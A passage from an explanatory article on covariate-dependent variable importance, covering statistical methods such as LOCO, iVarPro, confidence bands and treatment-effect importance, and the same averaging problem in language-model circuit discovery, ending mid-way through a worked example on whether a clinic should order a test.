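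A ratio and a difference can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the ratio is the error of the full predictor divided by the error of the predictor without the feature, so that 1 means the feature adds nothing. If body shape explains 20 units of the variance in blood pressure at every age, the difference is always 20. If the remaining variance is 80 at age 40 and 180 at age 70, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.90. By the ratio, body shape is less important at 70 because other sources of variation have grown, although its effect is unchanged.

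A simple estimate of such a ratio takes three steps:

1. Fit one flexible model with the feature and one without it.
2. Record each person's squared error under both models.
3. Average each set of errors over people of similar age, and divide one average by the other.

Dai and colleagues developed fully non-parametric estimators, which assume no formula for how the outcome depends on the features, and worked out how these estimators behave in large samples. The usual alternative, a regression with a term for age multiplied by body shape, typically forces the effect of body shape to change linearly with age.

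On real data, Dai and colleagues found that the association between body shape and systolic blood pressure weakens with age. Earlier medical studies had found the same with standard regression. This agreement is a useful check, but it cannot show what the method's extra flexibility adds. A relationship that no simple interaction term can describe makes a stronger case for the method.

### Slopes around one patient

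Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *Individual variable priority*, give a hypothetical example of why average importance is not enough. Age, cholesterol and smoking are the main predictors in a model of heart disease, but one patient's high risk comes mostly from a biomarker that has little importance on average. Their method, iVarPro, measures how steeply the expected outcome changes with each feature near that patient. If the outcome is $6x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $6x_2$, so $x_1$ matters greatly when $x_2$ is high and not at all when $x_2 = 0$.

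The method estimates the slopes from real cases only:

1. Grow many random decision trees, each of which divides the data into boxes of similar people.
2. To measure a feature, take a box and relax its limits on that feature, but keep its limits on all the others. The enlarged box contains people who differ mainly in the feature of interest.
3. Fit a straight line to the predicted outcomes of the people in the enlarged box, and take its slope. Cross-validation chooses how far to extend the box, up to one standard deviation.
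4. Average the slopes over all the boxes that contain the patient.

iVarPro creates no artificial cases, so it avoids the impossible combinations of feature values that marginal replacement produces. Lu and Ishwaran call it model-independent, and in their tests it was about equally accurate with predictions from random forests and from two kinds of boosted trees. It still needs a good model. When they used the raw outcomes instead of predictions, the errors were much larger in two of the three simulations with correlated features.

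Lu and Ishwaran compared iVarPro with SHAP, LIME and a case-specific random forest on three simulated outcomes. They used 250 or 2,000 cases and 10 or 200 features, only two of which affected the outcome, and repeated each setting 100 times. iVarPro agreed best overall with the true ranking of slopes, and its lead grew with the sample size. Ranking by slope favours methods that estimate slopes. SHAP measures how far a prediction lies from the average, so a feature with a steep slope can correctly get an attribution near zero when the patient's value is typical.

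Slopes also do not capture jumps. In one of the three simulations, the expected outcome is 1 when $x_2$ is at most 0.25, and $15x_2$ when $x_2$ is above 0.25 and $x_1$ is at most 0.5. A person with $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.24$ has a true slope of zero for both features, but raising $x_2$ to 0.26 would raise the expected outcome from 1 to 3.9. The gene variant in the clinic acts only through such a jump, so even an exact slope cannot describe its importance.

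The largest application used 18,964 patients who took a treadmill test for suspected heart disease and had a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) at rest. Over a median of 10.7 years, 1,585 of them died. Exercise capacity was among the strongest predictors across the cohort. Among the patients at highest risk, its slopes were largest for those with low capacity. The ST-segment, one of the ECG measurements, had large slopes for patients with moderate capacity.

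Survival curves showed the same pattern. Among high-risk patients, the ST-segment clearly separated those who lived longer from those who died sooner when their exercise capacity was moderate, but not when it was low. The curves come from the same patients as the slopes, so they do not show that the pattern would hold in other patients.

### Why intervals are harder to get

Even a global importance score can mislead when it is reported without an interval. *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* ranks 20 variables by their importance in predicting outcomes for 4,494 emergency patients. Gender came 11th, but its 95% interval included zero. Three measures of ambulance timing had low scores, but their intervals lay entirely above zero. Readers who saw only the ranking would probably have trusted gender more than the timing measures.

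Covariate-dependent scores are harder to estimate, partly because few people share any one profile. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so in a study of 10,000 patients, most may have a unique combination. Estimating a score for one profile therefore requires data from people with similar profiles, and including more people means including less relevant ones.

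Lu and Ishwaran give a formula for the error that results from this compromise. With $n$ people and a neighbourhood of width $h$, the error in a slope is roughly $h^2 + 1/\sqrt{nh^3}$, plus the error of the underlying model. The best width makes the first two terms equal, so their sum is proportional to $n^{-2/7}$. Halving that sum takes about 11 times as many people, whereas halving the error of a simple average takes four times as many.

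The target is also a function, with a value for every possible patient. If an analyst computes separate 95% intervals for many patients, some will probably miss the true value. Claims about all patients at once require a confidence band, which contains the entire function with a stated probability.

The third difficulty is that a score of exactly zero breaks the usual theory. Suppose the outcome is $\beta x_1$ plus noise, with $x_1$ independent of the other features and scaled to have variance 1, so that its population importance is $\beta^2$. If our estimate of $\beta$ is off by a random error $e$, the estimated importance is

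$$(\beta + e)^2 = \beta^2 + 2\beta e + e^2.$$

When $\beta$ is large, the middle term dominates and is normally distributed, so the usual intervals work. When $\beta$ is zero, the middle term vanishes, leaving only $e^2$, which is much smaller and never negative.

The usual 95% interval for the importance then excludes zero only if the estimate of $\beta$ is at least 3.92 standard errors from zero. For a useless feature this happens about once in 11,000 samples instead of the intended once in 20. The interval therefore has less power than an ordinary test of $\beta$. If the true $\beta$ is two standard errors from zero, the test detects it about 52% of the time and the interval only about 3% of the time.

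Williamson and colleagues had difficulty with the case of zero importance in their earlier work, and their 2021 framework includes a valid test for it. One common solution measures the full model's accuracy on one part of the data and the reduced model's accuracy on another, so that the two errors no longer cancel. Such tests detect importance less often because each part contains fewer people. The same difficulty arises in tests of whether two variables are related, and *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures at the boundary of the parameter* (2023) treats both cases as one general problem.

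Even for global scores, the theory of Williamson and colleagues requires a model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of training cases $n$ grows. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, doubt that flexible models meet this condition, because the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $d$ features. With 10,000 cases and 20 features, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/22}$ is 0.66. These are rates, not actual errors, but they illustrate how far practice may fall short of the assumption.

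### A confidence band for the whole function

Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, provide a band and a test that remain valid at zero. They developed the method for treatment effects, but it works in the same way for ordinary prediction. They begin with a signed score,

$$\gamma_j(x) = \mu(x) - \mu_{-j}(x_{-j}),$$

which is how much knowing feature $j$ changes the best prediction for this person. For marker A it is $x_1$ for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. Because the score can be positive or negative, zero is no longer at the edge of its range. In the simple example, this is like testing $\beta$ instead of $\beta^2$.

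The signed score can be too irregular to estimate well at every point, so Morzywołek and colleagues smooth it:

$$\gamma_j^K(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[K(x, X')\,\gamma_j(X')\big].$$

The weight $K(x, X')$ is highest for people similar to $x$ and falls towards zero as they become less similar. The error of the smoothed function shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. With suitable weights, such as a Gaussian curve, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is, so in principle a test of one is a test of the other.

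The width of the band comes from the bootstrap and is the same for everybody. One resamples the data many times, measures how far the estimated function as a whole moves each time, and takes the distance that 95% of the resamples stay within.

However, the band is for the smoothed function, and smoothing shrinks the scores of rare patients. Suppose only 1% of patients are carriers, and $K$ is 1 for people with identical features and 0 for everyone else. Carriers with both markers high then make up 0.25% of patients, and their score for marker A shrinks from 1 to 0.0025. A clinician could not read the band around 0.0025 as an interval for such a carrier's own score. The method is better suited to showing that a feature matters for somebody. Morzywołek and colleagues also describe how to limit the test to one part of the population, such as patients over 60.

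### Features that predict who benefits

In medicine, the quantity to predict is often the effect of a treatment, and not the outcome itself. Let $Y(1)$ be a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average difference among people with the same features:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\big].$$

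Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025) explain the standard distinction between prognostic and predictive features in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*. A feature is prognostic if it is associated with the outcome whatever treatment the patient receives, and predictive if the treatment effect varies with it. A feature can be both.

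Suppose that half of the patients in a randomised trial receive a drug ($T = 1$), and that the outcome is

$$Y = 3x_1 + T(1 + x_2) + \text{noise},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips between +1 and −1. The CATE is $1 + x_2$, so the drug adds 2 for patients with $x_2 = 1$ and nothing for the others.

| Feature | Importance for the outcome | Importance for the treatment effect |
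|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (prognostic) | 9 | 0 |
| $x_2$ (predictive) | 1/2 | 1 |

Both columns are population LOCO scores with squared error. A company that ranked biomarkers by their importance for the outcome would choose $x_1$, which is useless for deciding who should get the drug. Svensson and colleagues warn that assigning treatment by a biomarker that is only prognostic is likely to overstate the benefit for part of the population.

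Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) prove in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models and Their Relationship* that the permutation importance of the treatment itself is a weighted average of squared CATEs, provided that treatment is as good as random among people with the same features. In a trial that treats half of the patients, this importance is half the mean squared CATE. If a drug raises the outcome by 1 for half of the patients and lowers it by 1 for the other half, its average effect is 0 but its importance is 1/2, because squared effects don't cancel. A drug that raises everybody's outcome by 1 also has an importance of 1/2, so the importance shows that the treatment matters but not whether its effect varies.

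### Estimating an effect that nobody observes

Importance for the treatment effect is harder to estimate because each patient either receives the drug or does not, so nobody observes the difference. One solution is to compute a stand-in for it. If $\mu(1, x)$ and $\mu(0, x)$ are the expected outcomes with and without treatment, and $g$ is the probability of the treatment $a$ that the patient actually received, the stand-in is

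$$\frac{2a - 1}{g}\,\big(y - \mu(a, x)\big) + \mu(1, x) - \mu(0, x).$$

Suppose a treated patient in a trial with equal groups has an expected outcome of 4 with the drug and 3 without it, and an actual outcome of 5. The stand-in for this patient's treatment effect is 2 × (5 − 4) + 4 − 3 = 3. A single value is very noisy, but the average over people with the same features is their CATE. In a randomised trial this holds even if the outcome models are wrong, because the probabilities of treatment are known.

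Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2022), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, give each feature a global score by applying LOCO to the CATE instead of the outcome. They wanted to show clinicians what drives differences in treatment effect between patients, since clinicians hesitate to follow treatment rules they cannot inspect. Because the score is an average over the population, a biomarker that identifies a rare group with a large benefit can still score low.

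SHAP can give scores for individuals, but many ways of estimating the CATE combine several models, so it is unclear which model SHAP should explain. Svensson and colleagues propose estimating each patient's CATE by any method, fitting a boosted-tree model that predicts these estimates from the features, and applying SHAP to that second model. This approach is much faster when there are many features.

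The result depends on the accuracy of the CATE estimates. Suppose an analyst fits one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated ones, and subtracts their predictions. In the example above, the true slope of $x_1$ is 3 in both groups. If the fitted slopes are 3.2 and 2.9, the estimated CATE has a slope of 0.3 for $x_1$, and the SHAP values will wrongly show $x_1$ as predictive. This risk is greatest for strongly prognostic features, because even a small relative error in a large effect is large compared with most treatment effects.

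Morzywołek and colleagues used simulations to examine how well Shapley values can recover predictive features when the analysis allows for this uncertainty. They simulated studies of 250 to 2,000 people with five features and tested whether $x_1$ was important for the treatment effect, repeating each setting 1,000 times. When $x_1$ had no importance, the test gave false positives at about the intended rate. It often missed real effects in small samples, but much less often in larger ones. Averaging over 40 random orders of the features worked about as well as using the exact Shapley values.

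As with conditional Shapley scores for predictions, a positive Shapley importance does not show that the feature itself has an effect. When $x_1$ was correlated with features that modified the treatment effect, its importance was positive even though $x_1$ itself did not modify the effect.

For leave-one-out importance, Morzywołek and colleagues compared their test with Hines and colleagues' test, which gave too many false positives at these sample sizes. Hines and colleagues' test also had less power when the treatment effect changed smoothly with $x_1$, but more when the effect followed a rapid sine wave. The newer test uses smoothing, which flattens such a wave, so it is a poor choice for effects that change abruptly.

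Morzywołek and colleagues then analysed 597 people from a COVID-19 vaccine trial in seven countries. All had signs of an earlier infection, and about half had received the vaccine. The outcome was the level of antibodies against an Omicron strain on day 43. On both the Shapley measure and a measure of each feature alone, the vaccine's effect varied with country and with the antibody level before vaccination. People who started with fewer antibodies gained more from the vaccine, perhaps because the body limits how many it makes.

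### When equally accurate models disagree

Models fitted to the same data often predict equally well but rank the features differently, which is known as the Rashomon effect. These differences in model importance are real because the models use different features. Population importance, however, has only one true value for each feature, so at least some of the scores must be wrong.

Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance over all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that this range is unstable. They drew 500 resamples from a data set of 124 cases and identified all the good models for each. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model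 can do without it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

They solve this by averaging over both sources of variation. For each resampled data set, they find all the good models and compute the feature's importance in each. They then combine the results into one distribution, giving more weight to models that predict well in many of the samples. The distribution shows which values are typical as well as which are possible. In practice, the method requires a type of model for which a computer can list every good model, such as small decision trees.

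Another option is to average the models' predictions and compute the importance of the combined model, which can give different scores. Suppose $x_2$ is an almost perfect copy of $x_1$, both have variance 1, and the outcome equals $x_1$. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ are about equally accurate. Each feature has permutation importance 2 in one model and 0 in the other, so its average score is 1. In the combined model, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, each feature has a score of 1/2. Both scores differ from the population LOCO score, which is close to 0 for each feature.

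Paillard and colleagues argue for combining the models before computing LOCO or SAGE scores. The error in a LOCO score depends mainly on how far the full and reduced models fall short of the best possible predictors. Averaging the scores of several models leaves these shortfalls unchanged, but averaging their predictions reduces them. For squared error, combining $B$ models whose outputs have correlation $\rho$ multiplies the error by about $\rho + (1 - \rho)/B$, apart from sampling noise. With 10 models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by 45%. Simulations with random forests and neural networks confirmed the advantage. Conditional permutation importance showed almost no difference, because it uses the same model before and after replacing the feature's values, so most of the model's error cancels.

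Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Scoring the ensemble and averaging the single models' scores both identified well-known proteins such as leptin. Scoring the ensemble also identified two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass, for which the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

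These results are all global, so they cannot show whether the models disagree about everybody or only about a few patients. An analyst can find out by computing an individual score, such as LUCID, for the same patient under several good models. If a marker's score for that patient is 0 under half of the models and 2 under the other half, the average of 1 matches none of them.

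## Averaging over prompts in language models

Averages cause the same problem for researchers who study the inside of language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text, called a prompt, continues. Here the individuals are prompts, and the features are the network's internal components. Researchers measure each component's effect on the output for many prompts, average the effects, and treat the components with the largest averages as responsible for a behaviour. They call these components and the connections between them a circuit.

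### Measuring a component's effect

One much-studied prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". The output of interest is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The model components studied are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each word separately. A connection from one component to a later one is called an edge.

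To measure an edge, researchers run the model on a second prompt with the same structure but different names, and record the signal that the edge carries. They then run the original prompt again with that signal swapped in. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ as

$$M(x \mid e = e_{x'}) - M(x),$$

where $M$ is the output of interest and $e_{x'}$ is the signal from the second prompt.

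Doing this for every edge and every prompt takes too many runs, so most studies estimate the effect. They multiply the change in the signal by the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that signal. A few runs then give estimates for all the edges.

An edge's effect varies between prompts even when researchers compute it exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they used gradient estimates instead, it often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effects reflects real dependence on the prompt, and the increase comes from the approximation.

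As with tabular data, measured importance also depends on the replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny network that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the edge appears unimportant, but setting the signal to zero destroys the position information and makes the edge appear essential.

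### Cancellation across positions

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same edge operates at every token position. Most automatic methods sum an edge's effects over positions before averaging over prompts. An edge with an effect of 5 at one position and −4.5 at another then scores 0.5. An edge with an effect of 0.5 at each of 12 positions scores 6, although its effect is small at every position.

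Haklay and colleagues measured how often this changes the ranking of edges, using GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. They ranked edges once by summing absolute effects over positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel, and once by summing signed effects within each prompt before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for edges with many small effects gave 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control.

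They solve this by scoring each edge separately at each position. They tested the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 41. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and matched the model's behaviour about as well. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none.

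Positions are hard to compare across prompts of different lengths, so Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from human labels. But the roles must come in the same order in every prompt, and the method still averages over prompts.

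Effects can cancel across prompts too, because the usual procedure averages the signed effects and takes the absolute value only afterwards.

### Faithful on average

Researchers test a circuit by replacing all the signals outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. This measure, called faithfulness, is the circuit's score difference as a percentage of the full model's. It was 87% for a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John.

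Miller and colleagues computed this percentage separately for each prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts. It also did systematically better when the prompt named John before Mary than when Mary came first.

Even the average depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the full model's score difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher numbers for the same circuit.

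The example also shows how a harmless difference can produce an extreme percentage. On the second prompt the circuit is only 0.4 away from the model, closer than on the first, but the percentage is enormous because the model's own score difference is almost zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most extreme scores arise this way. Their scores varied widely even though they found a separate circuit for each prompt, which ruled out averaging as the cause. The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

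This largely explains away the outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. It doesn't show that all the variation between prompts is harmless, because Wu and colleagues made these comparisons among prompts that differed only in the names or other words filled in. They found that the model used different circuits for different wordings.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model never uses together. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding (recalling which object was in which box after reading a list). They found one circuit from each task alone and one from an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. The table shows the circuits' faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where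 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the circuit does no better than no circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges were in both the addition and entity-binding circuits, although the mixed circuit looks like a single mechanism for both tasks. Another 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 2% were in neither.

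Likewise, a circuit for the clinic's model based on all patients would include both markers and the gene variant. It would reproduce every patient's score exactly, although no patient's score depends on both markers. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that all the prompts use the same mechanism.

Researchers rarely mix tasks by accident, but prompts for the same task can also differ. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about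 the eighth object.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in GPT-2 small. They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement. The prompts fell into two groups by wording, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt favoured singular verbs when they used it to change the model's behaviour on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can word a task in countless ways.

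The order of the names also matters. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the task with Mary and John, and found that the circuits formed clear clusters. The clusters depended strongly on which name came first in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The effect of name order may explain why the circuit that Miller and colleagues tested fitted one order better than the other.

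Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, but 0.561 when they only resampled the original prompts at random. These results can be consistent with the others if each paraphrased set still contains a mixture of wordings, since the average over a mixture can be stable while its parts differ. The low overlap after resampling is a separate problem, because a published circuit may depend on the particular prompts used to find it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

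Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging, much as regional methods group people. They score every edge on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. Different circuits worked well on different sets of prompts, which suggests different mechanisms, though they treat the clusters only as hypotheses to test.

### Components that matter for a few prompts

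An average also drops components that matter only occasionally, and how many it drops depends on the components' size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of components with the highest scores for that prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

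The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's own circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. A list of the neurons that a task usually relies on therefore leaves out nearly all of the neurons that scored highest on a typical prompt.

Some of that gap is probably noise. The models had between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% for one prompt is at least 22,000 neurons, and many of these may barely affect the output. Switching off the few neurons that did recur usually reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

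Larger components are more consistent but less informative. Switching off a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off those of another task. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for everything.

An averaged circuit can still be useful for single prompts if one also measures how strongly each prompt activates it. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds a circuit by averaging over problems written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", then measures its activity on individual problems written in words. Accuracy was close to zero on problems where the circuit was barely active and rose with its activity. This is a correlation, but the activity measurement gives each prompt a score that the average alone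 could not provide.

### Graphs for a single prompt

Anthropic (2025) explains a model's output on one prompt at a time instead of averaging over prompts. Its method finds features, here meaning interpretable patterns of activity inside the model, and builds an attribution graph of how they influence one another and the output. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", such a graph can show the steps that lead the model to "Austin".

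A graph for one prompt doesn't average over prompts, so averaging can't hide a rare mechanism, but the graph also doesn't show how far the mechanism generalises. The model might use a different mechanism if the question named another city or were worded differently. Checking this takes more graphs, and in 2025 people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Automatic methods such as Franco and colleagues' make it easier to compare many prompts.

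Comparing them usually means averaging again, but there is more than one way to do it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed, words it in $m$ different ways, and gives each feature a score $\Phi(p)$ for each wording $p$. It combines these scores with a power mean,

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 1$, this is the ordinary average. *Circuit-Diff* uses $\rho = 1/2$, which favors features that recur across wordings, and $\rho = 2$, which favors features with a strong effect on any one wording. A feature that scores 1 on each of four wordings has the same ordinary average, 1, as a feature that scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest.

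| Combined score | Feature active on every wording | Feature active on one wording |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 1/2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| $\rho = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\rho = 2$ | 1 | 2 |

Reporting both scores separates the two kinds of feature. However, *Circuit-Diff* first discards any feature whose effect is positive for some wordings and negative for others. This keeps opposite effects from cancelling in the average, but it also removes features whose role depends on the wording.

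### What a single neuron contributes

No single description can be right for a neuron that does unrelated things in different contexts, and for years many researchers thought most neurons were like this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they are not. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

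A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron counts twice. A neuron that responds to one subject when positive and to an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job per pole, and those two jobs could still differ. Averaging a neuron's signed activations would mix the two poles. The 90% figure also depends on how one treats weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

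A neuron's description can also leave out rare contexts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, groups the circuits around a neuron into modes. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a summary of its typical behaviour could easily miss.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output, not just when they are active. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention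 John.

A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. The context therefore determines the size and sign of the contribution but not the line it lies along. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A neuron can thus have a stable meaning and still vary greatly in importance. The "John" neuron matters when the answer is "John" and may be irrelevant to most other prompts, so its average importance over a varied set of prompts would be low. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur across the prompts for a task.

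Even if single neurons have clear meanings, explaining a single prompt may take many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 open models need. For each token, it keeps only the most active neurons and switches off the rest, letting loss rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token, because it has far more neurons in total.

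## When a decision about one person needs conditional importance

Whether an average is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. A hospital choosing the tests on its standard admission form makes one decision for all its patients, so it needs only one number per test. A doctor who decides patient by patient whether to order a test needs to know how much it would add for each one.

### Which question each score answers

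| Question | Score | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which features should we collect for everyone? | Population LOCO, averaged over everybody | Past cases with outcomes |
| Which features does this model rely on overall? | Permutation importance or mean absolute SHAP | The model and a data set |
| For whom should we collect this feature? | Population LOCO as a function of context | Past cases with outcomes, and the new person's context |
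| How much could this prediction change with another plausible value of the feature? | LUCID | The model and the person's full record |
| Why is this prediction higher or lower than other people's? | Shapley value | The model, the full record and a comparison group |
| What would have led to a different decision? | Counterfactual explanation | The model and the full record |
| What would happen to the person if we changed the feature? | None of these | An experiment or a causal model |

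Global scores also suit a first audit of a model. An auditor new to the model cannot start with 10,000 rows of individual scores, but a bar chart of global scores quickly shows whether the model relies on something it should not, such as a postcode. A long bar is a good reason to investigate a feature, but a feature with a short bar may still be decisive for a small group.

### Should the clinic measure marker A?

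Suppose the clinic already has each patient's gene variant and marker B on file and is deciding whether to measure marker A. The test costs 0.6 per patient, in the same units as squared error, so it is worth ordering if it lowers the expected squared error by more than 0.6.

Knowing marker A lowers the error by 0.5 for the average patient, less than the 0.6 needed to justify the test. Testing everyone therefore loses 0.1 per patient, and a clinic that looks only at the global score would test nobody. But the test lowers the error by 1 for carriers and by 0 for non-carriers. Testing a carrier brings a net gain of 0.4, and half of the patients are carriers, so testing only carriers gains 0.2 per patient, averaged over all patients.

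The table gives the net gain per patient for three possible prices.

| Cost of the test | Test everyone | Test nobody | Test carriers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |

If the test costs 0.3, the global score of 0.5 correctly implies that testing everyone is better than testing nobody, but testing only carriers is better still. If it costs 0.6, testing carriers is still worthwhile because the test is worth 1 to them. If it costs 1.2, it isn't worth buying for anyone. The global score is below the cost in both of the last two cases, so it can't distinguish them.

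Write $\psi_A(C)$ for the importance of marker A in context $C$, and $k$ for the cost of the test. The best choice made separately in each context is never worse than the best single choice for everybody:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\psi_A(C) - k,\ 0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi_A(C)] - k,\ 0\big).$$

A covariate-dependent importance score can improve the decision to use a feature only when the feature is worth its cost for some people and not for others. If the importance is above the cost in every context, or below it in every context, the global average leads to the same decision, even if the importance varies a great deal.

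Comparing a test's benefit with its cost requires a difference in error, because the cost is an absolute amount. Dai and colleagues measure importance as a ratio of errors, but a test that halves the error lowers it by 0.5 if the error was 1 and by only 0.005 if it was 0.01. An analyst who has the ratio must also estimate the error without the test to calculate the difference.

Squared error may also be the wrong measure of a test's value. A test can make predictions more accurate without changing anyone's treatment, in which case it has no value for this decision. A clinic deciding how much a test is worth should, where it can, measure the loss by the consequences of its treatment decisions.

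### What the clinic knows before the test

The gain of 0.2 depends on knowing who the carriers are before ordering the test. Suppose instead that the clinic has only marker B on file. The best prediction is then half the value of marker B, with a mean squared error of 0.75. Adding marker A for everyone lowers the error to 0.5, so marker A is worth 0.25 per patient. Its LOCO score is 0.5 because that score assumes the clinic already has the other features.

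The clinic could also buy the gene test. At a price of 0.2 per patient, its options are as follows.

| What the clinic does | Remaining error | Cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
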